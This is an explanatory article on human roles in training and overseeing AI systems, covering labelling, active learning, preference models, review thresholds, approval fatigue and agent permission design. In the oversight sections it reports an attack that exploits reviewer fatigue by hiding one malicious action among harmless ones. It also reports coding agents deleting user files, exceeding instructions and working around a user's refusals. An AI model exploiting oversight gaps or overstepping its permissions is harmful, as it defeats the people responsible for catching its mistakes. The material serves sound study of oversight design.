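A language model can play a customer only because people's words, and often their judgements, went into its training. Developers collect these judgements in several steps, and people do a different job at each. Suppose a company wants a program that picks out complaints from its customers' messages. Someone first decides what counts as a complaint. Others label messages, settle their disagreements, and may then label more messages that the program selects. If the program also drafts replies, people compare the drafts in pairs. Finally, someone audits the result.

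### Defining the categories

Labellers need a codebook, a set of written rules, to decide cases such as whether "Still waiting for my parcel, thanks" is a complaint or a question. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, took one labelling task from each of 14 published political-science studies. They labelled 100 texts per task without discussing them, while 13 language models and 165 crowd workers (people who do small paid tasks online) applied the same codebooks. When the researchers clarified a vague codebook, they agreed more with each other and with the more capable models.

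A stricter rule can also make labels worse. If every message containing the word "refund" counts as a complaint, labellers will agree perfectly but mislabel "thanks for the quick refund". Nakamura and colleagues recommend applying a draft codebook by hand to a small random sample, because unclear cases seldom show up until someone tries to label them.

### Labelling and measuring agreement

Labellers make many mistakes, and their accuracy depends on the task. For *An Analysis of Active Learning Algorithms using Real-World Crowd-sourced Text Annotations*, Totakura, Singh and colleagues (2026) had nine or ten crowd workers label each of three sets of 3,000 texts. The workers were right 74% of the time on the topics of news articles, 79% on types of financial complaint and 56% on film genres, which they had to guess from plot summaries.

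Crowdsourced labels can become expensive when many of them have to be discarded. For *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), a study of whether "they" refers to one person or several, researchers paid 41 crowd workers and had to discard the answers of 23, which raised the price per 100 usable examples from $40.98 to $93.33. The price with local students was $68.75, and they were more accurate than the crowd workers who called themselves experts in English.

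Subject expertise doesn't guarantee useful labels. *Machine learning to optimize literature screening in medical guideline development* describes simulations of a program that learned from people's labels which articles were worth reading. In the first dataset, the program saved 32% of the screening work with clinicians' labels and 58% with research methodologists' labels. In two other datasets, it made almost no difference who labelled the articles.

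Most projects have no list of correct answers, so they have two people label the same items and measure how often they agree. Some of that agreement is luck. Imagine that two labellers agree on 85 of 100 messages, and that one marks 70 as complaints and the other 75. If they had chosen at random in those proportions, both would have said "complaint" 0.70 × 0.75 = 52.5% of the time and both "not a complaint" 0.30 × 0.25 = 7.5% of the time, which makes 60% by chance. Cohen's kappa measures how far the labellers got beyond that:

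kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.85 − 0.60) ÷ (1 − 0.60) = 0.625

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Krippendorff's alpha, which Nakamura and colleagues used, makes a similar correction for chance and works with any number of labellers.

Kappa's correction for chance agreement is largest when one category is rare. Two reviewers for *The AI risk repository*, a database of risks from AI, first judged the same 23 articles for relevance and agreed on 21 of them, or 91%. If each had rejected nine articles in ten, they would be expected to agree on 82% by chance, and kappa would be about 0.5. A high kappa shows only that labellers apply the rules in the same way, and they may all be making the same mistake.

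### Settling disagreements

The usual way to settle a disagreement between labellers is to ask more people and take a vote. If three labellers are each right 75% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 84% of the time. Totakura and colleagues found that having several workers label the same text tended to work better than looking for the single best worker.

Labellers' mistakes are far from independent. If ten workers with 74% accuracy erred independently, all ten would get the same news article wrong about once in 700,000 articles, but all ten were wrong on the same 89 of the 3,000 articles. Nakamura and colleagues also found that texts which divided the three researchers divided the language models and the crowd workers. Some of these texts are ambiguous, and others may fall between two categories. A vote corrects careless mistakes, but it can't settle cases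 the codebook leaves open. For those, someone has to change the rule and relabel the affected examples, or record that the text has two defensible labels.

### Letting the model choose the next examples

Labelling a message that the model already classifies correctly adds little. In active learning, the model's own uncertainty determines which examples a person labels next:

1. People label a small random set of examples for training and a separate random set for testing.
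2. The developers train the model on the training set.
3. The model estimates the probability of each category for every unlabelled example, and the program calculates how uncertain each estimate is.
4. The program sends the most uncertain examples to a person.
5. The person labels them, and they join the training set.
6. The cycle repeats from step 2 until the money runs out or the model does well enough on the test set.

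A common measure of uncertainty is entropy, −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, summed over all the categories, where *p* is the probability of each. With two categories, it ranges from 0 bits, when the model gives one category a probability of 1, to 1 bit, when both are equally likely. For a message with a 0.70 probability of being a complaint, the entropy is 0.70 × 0.515 + 0.30 × 1.737 = 0.88 bits.

| Message | Probability that it is a complaint | Uncertainty |
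|---|---|---|
| A | 0.98 | 0.14 bits |
| B | 0.70 | 0.88 bits |
| C | 0.52 | 1.00 bits |

If the person can label only one message, the program sends them C. Retraining may change the probabilities for A and B, so the program then calculates them again. The method can't find mistakes that the model makes with high confidence. For example, if A is really a thank-you note, the program probably won't send it to anyone.

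Retraining after every label is usually too slow, so people label in batches. A batch of the most uncertain messages may contain twenty versions of the same awkward sentence, so many developers also require variety within the batch.

### How many labels active learning saves

In *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring*, McEwen, Zhang and Stowell (2026) reviewed 164 studies on wildlife recordings and photographs. Seven of them reported a percentage saving in labelling and also tested choosing examples at random. The average saving was 64% and the largest 89%. Repetitive data can inflate such figures. A forest camera may take thousands of nearly identical pictures, so labelling a small share of them would be enough however it was chosen. In most of the studies, nobody labelled anything during the test, because the researchers revealed labels that already existed. They therefore treated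 every label as taking the same effort, although the examples a model is unsure of often take an expert longest.

A fairer measure is the speed-up factor from Kath, Gouvêa and Sonntag's *The Speed-up Factor* (2026). It divides the number of labels a method needs by the number random sampling needs to reach the same performance. In *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark on failures in systems that people and AI control together, choosing by uncertainty took 300 labels and random sampling took 400, a factor of 0.75. In one of Kath and colleagues' experiments, on photographs, active learning needed more labels than random sampling, so the factor was above 1.

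Studies disagree about which method is best. In *Survey of Active Learning Hyperparameters*, Gonsior, Rieß and colleagues (2025) attribute this to the number of settings researchers can vary, such as the dataset, the batch size and the model, and ran more than 4.6 million combinations to study their effects. They cite an early comparison in which random sampling beat most methods in 89% of experiments. Results also vary for margin sampling, which selects examples whose two most likely categories are closest in probability. It was the best method in the tests for *probly* (2026), a software package for measuring uncertainty, where most alternatives failed to beat random sampling on tables of data. But in a study of long sound recordings that McEwen and colleagues review, it was the only one of seven methods that never beat random sampling.

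People who have used active learning mostly like it. Romberg, Schröder and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP*, surveyed 144 specialists in language technology and collected reports on 33 recent projects with human labellers. For 28 of those projects, the respondent would use the method again. However, the survey went to hundreds of people who had published on active learning, so it probably reached more enthusiasts than a random sample would have.

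### When random sampling does better

Outliers are one reason active learning fails. *Mind Your Outliers!* (Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) tested eight active-learning methods on models that answer questions about pictures. Across five models and four datasets, the methods did little or no better than random choice, and sometimes worse. They kept selecting groups of questions that the models could not learn to answer, such as questions that required reading a sign in the picture or knowing what a car's badge stood for. Active learning saved more labels when these groups were removed from the pool. A model's probabilities do not show whether it is uncertain because an example is informative or because the model cannot learn it.

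A later change of model can also cancel the benefit, since the examples suited the model that selected them. Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2018), in *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning*, trained a neural network on a fifth of the available film reviews. It was 67.2% accurate with a random fifth and 65.1% with a fifth that a simpler kind of model had selected. In sorting questions by subject, the same network did slightly better with the simpler model's selection than with random examples. A company usually keeps its labels longer than its models and can't know in advance whether the selected examples will help or hurt a later model.

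Labels from active learning are also unsuitable for testing the model, because they mostly cover hard cases and make it look worse than it is. McEwen and colleagues therefore divide the budget for experts' time between training and testing, and criticise studies that count only the training part. A company with money for 1,000 labels might spend 300 on a random test set, so active learning could make savings only on the other 700.

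### Correcting a model and seeing the effect

In active learning, a person answers questions that the program selects and may wait a long time between batches. Romberg and colleagues' respondents reported waits from under a minute to a week. In interactive machine learning, the user decides what to correct and sees the effect at once. For example, when an employee moves a refund request from "question" to "complaint", the program immediately re-sorts the rest of the inbox. If a dozen thank-you notes land among the complaints, she can see that the program has generalised too broadly and give it a counterexample. IEEE distinguishes both methods from machine teaching, in which an expert controls what the model learns from.

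In *Interactive Program Synthesis for Modeling Collaborative Physical Activities from Narrated Demonstrations* (2025), 20 people taught a system joint physical activities by showing and describing them. The system then demonstrated what it had learned, and the users corrected it. The completeness of what it had learned rose by about 17% on average, mostly after a single round of corrections. Correctness rose by about 7%, but this could have been chance because the study was so small.

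Users are poor judges of whether their corrections have worked. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (2020), participants saw 90 pictures, 18 of them misclassified. Some believed their feedback updated the model after each round, while others believed it went to the researchers at the end. Those who thought they were training the model trusted it less and considered it less accurate, although everyone saw the same number of errors. The researchers had written all the classifications by hand, so no model was being trained. A separate test set measures progress better than users' impressions do.

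### Comparing two outputs

Most people can say which of two replies to an angry customer is better, even though nobody can write down the one correct reply. Training on preferences uses such comparisons. Developers first train a reward model to give each output a score that fits people's choices, then train the main model to produce outputs with high scores. The second stage is reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and reward. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) applied this method to short pieces of an agent's behaviour. The developers saved effort by asking about the pairs on which several models' predictions differed most, a form of active learning. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) reports that people needed to give feedback on as little as 1% of the agent's actions.

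The Bradley-Terry model connects scores with choices. If output A has score *a* and output B has score *b*, the probability that a person prefers A is

*P*(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(−(*a* − *b*)))

Equal scores give each option a 50% probability of being chosen. A difference of 1 gives the higher-scored option a probability of 1 ÷ (1 + 0.368) = 73%, and a difference of 2 gives it 88%. During training, the penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the person's choice. If the person chose A and the model scored A one point higher, the penalty is 0.31. If the model scored A one point lower, the penalty is 1.31, and training shifts the scores more towards the person's choice.

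Only the difference between the two scores matters, so scores of 3 and 2 predict the same choices as scores of −7 and −8. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, the model learns which answer should score higher, not whether either is good. If both drafts promise the customer a refund the company doesn't give, the better-written one still scores higher.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists further assumptions that often fail in practice. The formula assumes preferences are consistent, so that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. It also assumes one score captures everything people care about and that it doesn't matter who is judging. Suppose half the raters always prefer short replies and the other half always prefer long ones. The model learns that length makes no difference, even though every rater has a strong preference.

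### Auditing the labels

Errors can remain after every earlier step, even in widely used datasets. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) finds errors in 42.5% and 42% of the items in two collections of English sentences paired with translations into formal logic. Correcting them changed the measured performance of language models by up to 23 percentage points.

Rechecking everything is often too expensive, so the same project used a language model to pick out the items most likely to be wrong. With the best settings, a person could bring the labels to 90% accuracy after reviewing 20% of one collection and 5% of the other. This kind of audit repairs a dataset efficiently, but the reviewer sees mainly suspicious items, so estimating how many errors the dataset contained requires a random sample. If an auditor rechecks 200 random labels and finds 10 wrong, the true error rate is probably between about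 3% and 9%.

### What people have handed over to models

Language models now do much of the labelling. In Nakamura and colleagues' study, all but one older model agreed with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with one another, and much more often than the crowd workers did. Models do best where the answer is fairly objective. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) notes that they can match or outperform crowd workers on tasks such as finding names in a text, but have more trouble as the number of categories grows. People increasingly check and correct the models' labels, and *DALL* (2026) warns that this exposes them to automation bias.

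In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, models also compare outputs in place of people. In one well-known version, developers write a list of principles and the model judges which of two answers follows them better. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) summarises a 2024 comparison of models trained on human feedback and on AI feedback. People had no significant preference between them for summaries and helpful conversation, but rated the model trained on AI feedback as more harmless. Some later work found that AI feedback could make answers less correct.

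Human and AI feedback tend to have different errors. People's choices vary a great deal, and this variation averages out over many comparisons. An AI judge is consistent, but if it favours long answers, more comparisons will only reinforce that bias in the trained model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes methods that combine many cheap AI comparisons with a small number of careful human ones, which can correct the bias.

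Some human labellers have used language models to do their work without telling anyone. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) cites a 2023 estimate that 30% to 40% of crowd workers used language models to produce text, and a 2025 study in which 34% of participants on the recruitment site Prolific said they used them for open-ended questions. Both figures concern writing, so the share may be different for workers who only choose a category. Even so, a project that checks a model's labels against crowd workers' labels may be checking them against labels that a model also produced.

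### What is lost without people

Small errors in a model's labels can produce wrong conclusions. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) used 18 models to repeat 37 labelling tasks from 21 published social-science studies, then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. They compared each conclusion with the one that human labels supported. About 31% of conclusions were wrong with the best models and half with the small ones. In most of these errors, the models' labels failed to show a real effect. By choosing among models and rewording the instructions a few times, a dishonest researcher could have produced a false effect in 94% of cases where there was none.

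This seems to conflict with Nakamura and colleagues' finding that models label about as well as people, but both can be true because average agreement doesn't reveal errors that lean in one direction. For example, two parties might each give 1,000 speeches, 20% of them about the economy. If a model's only errors are marking 5% of one party's non-economic speeches as economic, it is 98% accurate. Yet it reports 24% for that party and 20% for the other, a difference that would be statistically significant in a standard test.

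The two studies also differ on what counts as an error. Baumann and colleagues treated the human labels as correct, while Nakamura and colleagues argue that many disagreements come from ambiguous texts. If Nakamura and colleagues are right, some of the 31% are cases where the human labels led to the wrong answer. Newer models may also do better than those Baumann and colleagues tested.

The remedy is to keep some human labels. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends that experts label 5% to 10% of the texts, so that researchers can estimate and correct the model's bias. A 10% random sample of the speeches would include only about four of the mislabelled ones, which is enough to suggest a problem but gives only a rough estimate of its size. Baumann and colleagues found that such corrections prevented false discoveries but could make researchers miss many more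 real effects. When they used 100 human labels and no model labels, false discoveries fell to around 10%, compared with 30% to 40% when they mixed human and model labels without correction. A sample that small will also miss many real effects, so it suits research where a false discovery would be the worse mistake.

### Why training is not oversight

Helping to train a model is not the same as overseeing its use. Wilson and colleagues make this point about labellers, and it also applies to raters who compare drafts, since they don't see the replies that customers later receive.

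Labels also cover only the cases that existed when people made them. If the company launches a new product in spring, customers will complain in words that no labeller has seen, and the model may misclassify their messages with high confidence. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2022), a review of the field, makes a similar point that involving a person in training doesn't guarantee a trustworthy model. The company therefore needs someone to review the model's outputs after deployment, with the authority to withdraw it. It should also have people label a fresh random sample of live messages at regular intervals, because last year's test set can't show that customers have started writing about something else.

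## Choosing which outputs and actions a person reviews

A company that uses a model to sort its customers' messages needs a rule for choosing which results a person reviews, because checking every one would cost about as much as sorting by hand. The rule matters as much as the reviewer's skill, since reviewers can't catch errors in results they never see.

| Basis for review | Example | Main weakness |
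|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | Messages whose category the model considers less than 90% certain | Misses confident mistakes |
| High stakes | Every message that mentions an injury | Misses serious cases that nobody thought to list |
| Random sample | One message in 100, whatever its content | Misses most errors, because it covers few outputs |

Most systems should use all three, because each catches errors that the others miss. The random sample also measures how well the other rules work. If 1% of the outputs that skip review are wrong, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one error.

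### Chow's rule and learning to defer

In 1957 C. K. Chow, an engineer who studied machines that read printed characters, worked out when such a machine should refuse to decide. Under his rejection rule, the machine passes a case on if the expected cost of its own error is higher than the cost of passing it on. If *p* is the probability that the machine's best answer is right, *L* is the loss from an error and *c* is the cost of a review, it should pass the case on when

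(1 − *p*) × *L* > *c*, or equivalently *p* < 1 − *c* ÷ *L*

If a review costs $4 and sending a message to the wrong department costs $20, the confidence threshold for skipping review is 1 − 4 ÷ 20 = 80%. If the mistake costs $1,000, the threshold is 99.6%. A single threshold for every kind of message is therefore too strict for some and too lax for others.

In this form, the rule assumes that the reviewer is always right. Learning to defer drops that assumption. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) train a classifier together with a "rejector", which decides whether the classifier or a human expert should handle each case. The training data include samples of the expert's decisions, so the rejector can learn where the expert does better. If only accuracy matters, the ideal rejector sends a case to the expert when the expert is more likely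 than the classifier to get it right.

For example, the model may have a 70% chance of correctly classifying a message full of product codes, compared with 60% for staff, and a 90% chance with a sarcastic message, compared with 98% for staff. A threshold of 80% would send the first message to staff and leave the second to the model, which is the wrong choice in both cases. Staff may also know things that the model doesn't, such as what the customer said on the phone yesterday. *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* (2022) extends the method to a choice among several experts.

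The method needs experts' answers to many examples, and the rejector learns the strengths of those particular experts. If half the team leaves, the company has to collect new answers.

### When confidence is wrong

Chow's rule works only if the model's confidence is accurate. A model is calibrated if 90% of the outputs it gives 90% confidence are right, and likewise at every other level. To check this, a company can group outputs by confidence, have people label a random sample from each group, and compare the model's average confidence with the share that was right. In this invented example, the model is overconfident:

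| Share of outputs | Average confidence | Share right |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 70% | 68% |
| 30% | 90% | 85% |
| 50% | 99% | 95% |

The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the share of outputs in each group: 0.2 × 2 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.5 × 4 = 3.9 percentage points. Even a gap this small can have a large effect on review. With a $4 review and a $200 loss per error, Chow's threshold is 98%, so the bottom group skips review. But 5% of the outputs in that group are wrong, so the expected loss is $10 per output, more than the $4 review. The company should replace the model's confidence with the measured share of correct outputs, and repeat the measurement when the messages or the model change.

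Calibrated confidence doesn't always help in choosing which cases a person should review. A model that is right 93% of the time and assigns 93% confidence to every message is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't distinguish the messages it gets right from those it gets wrong.

A confidence threshold can also be nearly useless when a model is confident in its mistakes. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, used a language model to classify 120 AI agent tools by whether they could spend money, delete things and so on. Only three tools fell below the confidence threshold of 0.6. When Yan simulated rules that banned each type of action, the system failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have blocked. Sending the low-confidence tools to a person reduced this to 11%, but raised the share of harmless tools that caused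 a needless interruption from 4% to 7%.

### When a review is worth its cost

Reviewers miss some errors and wrongly overturn some correct outputs, so a fuller calculation needs six quantities:

- *e* is the error rate, the share of outputs that are wrong.
- *h* is the catch rate, the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer notices and corrects.
- *L* is the loss from each uncorrected error.
- *c* is the cost of one review.
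- *f* is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overturns.
- *B* is the loss from each of those.

Review pays when

*e* × *h* × *L* > *c* + (1 − *e*) × *f* × *B*

The left side is the average loss that a review prevents. The right side is the cost of the reviewer's time plus the average damage from overturning correct outputs. Solving for the error rate gives

*e* > (*c* + *f* × *B*) ÷ (*h* × *L* + *f* × *B*)

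Suppose a review takes five minutes of a reviewer who costs $48 an hour, so *c* is $4. The reviewer catches half the errors, each error costs $1,000, and the reviewer wrongly overturns 3% of correct outputs at a cost of $100 each. Review then saves money if the error rate is above 7 ÷ 503, or about 1.4%. If the reviewer catches only a quarter of the errors, the break-even rate rises to 7 ÷ 253, or about 2.8%. The company can estimate the catch rate by testing reviewers on outputs with known errors.

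Human review that saves money can start to lose it when the model improves. If 3% of outputs are wrong, having the reviewer who catches half the errors check 1,000 outputs saves about $8,100 after costs. If only 1% are wrong, the reviewer prevents $5,000 of losses, but the checking costs $4,000 and the wrongly overturned outputs cost another $2,970. The reviewer may also catch a smaller share of errors as they become rarer, because someone who has just seen 200 correct outputs expects the next one to be correct too.

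The company can then stop reviewing everything and concentrate on the outputs most likely to be wrong. If a tenth of the outputs contain half of the remaining errors, 5% of the outputs in that tenth are wrong, and reviewing each one gains the company about $18 on average.

The size of the loss matters as much as the error rate. If an error costs $100,000, review saves money once more than 0.014% of outputs are wrong. If the company can reverse a mistake for $20, review saves money only when more than 54% are wrong, so it is better to let the outputs through and fix the mistakes later. The formula does not suit losses that nobody can reasonably price, such as a death.

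### How many cases a reviewer can handle

A reviewer who spends five minutes on each case can clear 96 cases in eight hours without a break. If the system flags 120 cases a day, the queue grows by 24 a day and after 20 working days contains 480 cases, a full week's work. The reviewer could keep up by spending four minutes on each case, but the catch rate would probably fall without anyone noticing.

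Queues form even when reviewers have enough total time, because cases arrive unevenly and some take longer than others. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, if a reviewer can handle 96 cases a day and receives 72, each case waits 15 minutes on average. At 90 cases a day, the average wait is 75 minutes. A company that needs quick answers should plan for well under 96 cases a day per reviewer. It should also rank cases by how much a review would help, instead of flagging everything above a fixed level of risk.

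In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated what happens when reviewers tire. A program scored the risk of 125 actions proposed by a coding agent, such as deleting files or publishing software, and sent the riskier ones to a simulated reviewer. This reviewer made no mistakes for a set number of cases, then became two percentage points less reliable with each further case, down to a minimum reliability of 20%.

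| Cases before the reviewer tires | Share of actions sent for review in the safest setting | Dangerous actions that got through in that setting | Dangerous actions that got through when the reviewer saw everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In Turan's simulation, sending everything for review was never the safest choice. This result follows from Turan's assumption about how people tire, so it shows what could happen, not how often it does. It also suggests that an attacker could exploit the reviewer's fatigue. In another simulation, an attacker hid one malicious action among 50 harmless ones. A program that flagged 88% of the harmless actions tired the reviewer so much that the attack succeeded 40% of the time, while one that flagged 26% stopped the attack every time.

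### Agents that ask before acting

Agents that run commands, send email or buy things often wait for a person to approve each action. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, long worked this way by default. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. Careful reviewers could also have a high approval rate, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of requests if only one in 100 were bad. But the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work, so they seem to examine a whole plan more closely than a single command.

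The company also hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Researchers call this decline approval fatigue. The testers may have been less careful than people at work because none of their own files were at risk, and Anthropic was arguing for its own alternative to these requests. Still, a catch rate of 5% would raise the break-even error rate in the earlier example from 1.4% to 13%. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for agents acting faster than people can review them, and warns that this can happen unnoticed long before anything fails.

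Many users avoid approval requests. By Anthropic's count, 62% have at some point switched off the checks or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. Users seem to become more willing to do this with experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals about 20% of the time, and people with 750 sessions more than 40% of the time. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. They have moved from approving actions in advance (in the loop) to monitoring the agent and stepping in when needed (on the loop), which works only if they notice a problem in time.

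*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analyses 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents misusing access to files. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 identified a weakness that had not yet caused harm. In one case, an agent trying to delete a file named "~" deleted the user's entire home folder, because the system uses that symbol for the folder.

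Problems with human review contributed to 105 of the 290 cases. In 80 of them the user had chosen to approve everything automatically, and in 31 the approval request lacked the information needed to judge it. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. Where the reports made clear whether the user could recover, 40% of the losses were at least partly permanent. People rarely post about an agent that behaved well, so the reports can't show how common such damage is.

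In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked software practitioners how they decide whether to approve an agent's requests. They interviewed 18 people between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Nearly half (48%) said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default. About three quarters look harder at requests to change or delete files or to gain extra privileges, and 62% would never let an agent see sensitive data. A third said they had become less careful over time.

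These accounts are self-reported, and the approval figures suggest that people may be less careful in practice. One interviewee said that having to click every ten seconds defeats the purpose of a faster tool. Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to treat repeated approval as a lasting preference, because it may reflect fatigue or a deadline.

### Delegating the decision to a program or a rule

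Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans have used "auto mode" by default, in which a program reviews actions in place of the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how the system sorts them:

1. Actions that only read or search go ahead without review.
2. Changes to files inside the project also go ahead, because the user can inspect and reverse them.
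3. An AI classifier checks everything else, including most commands and anything that affects files outside the project.

If the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer method or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to decide.

In the experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. The software developer Simon Willison agrees that auto mode is better than constant approval requests, but points out that it still let 11% through. In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which the agent had exceeded its instructions, the classifier missed 17%. These cases were probably harder, because in most of the misses the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had authorised the action. The classifier blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes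 changes to live systems.

Letting people set rules in advance can also reduce approval requests. Yan tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through the same day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned tasks, such as buying an airport lounge pass. One group approved or refused every action. A second group decided only on the ten actions that an AI reviewer referred to them, including all seven unrequested ones. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

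People who wrote rules blocked about 40% of the unrequested actions, compared with 60% for those who decided every action and 54% for those who had an AI reviewer. Only the difference from the group that decided every action was statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. The low rate came mostly from "ask" rules, which made up 114 of the 140 rules people wrote. Participants in this group approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead at the time, and "allow" rules let through the other 15.

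The rule-writers may have approved so much because they felt that their rules had already dealt with the danger, but Yan's experiment could not test this. The rules cut the average number of requests from 18 to 10.9, but they did not reliably save time once the time spent writing them was included. The rule-writers still felt as much in control as the other groups did.

Categories as broad as "spending money" also make a firm answer difficult, since "never" would block the airport ride that the user asked for. Yan suggests narrower rules, such as allowing messages to one specific person. Broad categories don't fully explain the choice of "ask", though, because 23 of the 35 rule-writers chose it for private information even though every such action in the simulation was unrequested.

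### Requests that help people decide

An approval request that describes only an agent's next step may omit the reason to refuse it. Suppose a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor, but the agent copies the individual invoices into a file and asks to send the auditor that file. The recipient is correct and the file name looks harmless, so the user sees no reason to object.

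In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) had 80 volunteers judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer saw one of four designs.

| The request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
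| The exact action, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same information, with the combined consequence in a single statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. Stating the consequence probably helped further, but the study was too small to rule out chance. The volunteers expected unsafe requests, and half the requests they saw were unsafe, so they probably caught more than people at work would. The statement will be incomplete if the program that traces earlier steps misses a connection. In a separate test, that program detected 89% of 120 violations.

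This example applies the cost formula with the user's time at $60 an hour, an unsafe action at $1,000 and a wrongly refused safe action at $10. If 2% of requests are unsafe, the short description gains about $8 per request and the statement of consequences about $13. If 0.1% are unsafe, both designs lose money, and the statement loses more. Detailed requests are worth the user's time only when a system asks rarely and about actions that are fairly likely to be harmful.

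An agent can ask for approval less often if its actions can be undone. Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that holds an agent's changes in a temporary area until the user accepts them. After each command, it gives the agent a list of what changed, and the agent can restore an earlier state. In 11 test tasks, an ordinary-looking command secretly deleted or overwrote files. The agent noticed and reversed the damage in eight, and in the other three the changes were still waiting for the user's decision. On 112 routine tasks, Claude Code needed 0.4 user responses per task with YoloFS and 0.9 without it. A program gave those responses, so the tests don't show whether a person would notice the damage in the final review.

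An agent can't take back a sent email or a leaked password, so YoloFS still prompts the user before the agent reads sensitive files. In Anthropic's analysis of nearly a million actions by agents that its customers had built, another AI model classified only 0.8% as irreversible. If that share is roughly right, a system could request approval for every irreversible action and still rarely interrupt people. For reversible actions, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel, instead of requiring approval first.

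Salerno and colleagues recommend that each approval request show whether the user can reverse the action, and how. They also recommend letting a refusal cover more than one command. One of their interviewees refused several requests, and the agent then stopped asking and continued another way. If a user denies access to a password file, the refusal also needs to specify whether the agent may look for the password elsewhere.

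## Deciding which conversations need a person

An approval request concerns an action, which a system can sort by its cost or by whether anyone can undo it. A customer-service chatbot also needs a rule for passing whole conversations to staff, and the usual reason for doing so is that some conversations require human empathy. That claim combines three separate questions:

1. Do people find the chatbot's replies empathic?
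2. Does it matter to them who sent the reply?
3. Are they better off afterwards?

Empathy also has several parts. Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, distinguish three that most researchers accept:

- Cognitive empathy is recognising what another person feels.
- Emotional empathy is sharing that feeling.
- Motivational empathy is wanting to protect or improve the other person's wellbeing.

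Suppose a customer writes that the airline has cancelled her flight and she will miss her father's funeral. An agent with cognitive empathy recognizes that she is grieving as well as annoyed. One with emotional empathy feels some of her sadness, and one with motivational empathy starts looking for another flight.

Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, point out that AI has no feelings to share and no genuine motive to relieve suffering. They also describe the opposing view, that what matters is whether the recipient feels cared for. A written reply can show signs of all three kinds of empathy whether a person or an AI wrote it, and ratings measure only those signs. A chatbot that can rebook a customer's flight may be more useful to her than a sympathetic agent who can't.

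### How empathic the replies seem

*AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues, *British Medical Bulletin*, October 2025) reviews 15 studies that compared chatbots' replies to patients with those of health professionals. In 13 of the studies, raters gave at least one chatbot significantly higher marks for empathy. The two exceptions both concerned dermatology.

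Howcroft and colleagues combined the results of 13 studies. The chatbots' advantage was 0.87 standard deviations, or about two points on a ten-point scale. If you picked one chatbot reply and one human reply at random, the chatbot's would score higher about 73% of the time. The gap varied widely between studies and was largest, at 2.08 standard deviations, in the study most like customer service, which compared ChatGPT with hospital staff who answer patients' complaints.

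These ratings have several weaknesses. In every study the raters were observers, not the patients who had asked for help. All the comparisons used text, so raters could not consider a doctor's tone of voice or facial expression. Only one study used a validated empathy scale, and most of the others asked a single question. *AI is beating doctors at empathy* (Howick, 2025), a commentary by one of the review's co-authors, nevertheless describes the raters as using validated tools.

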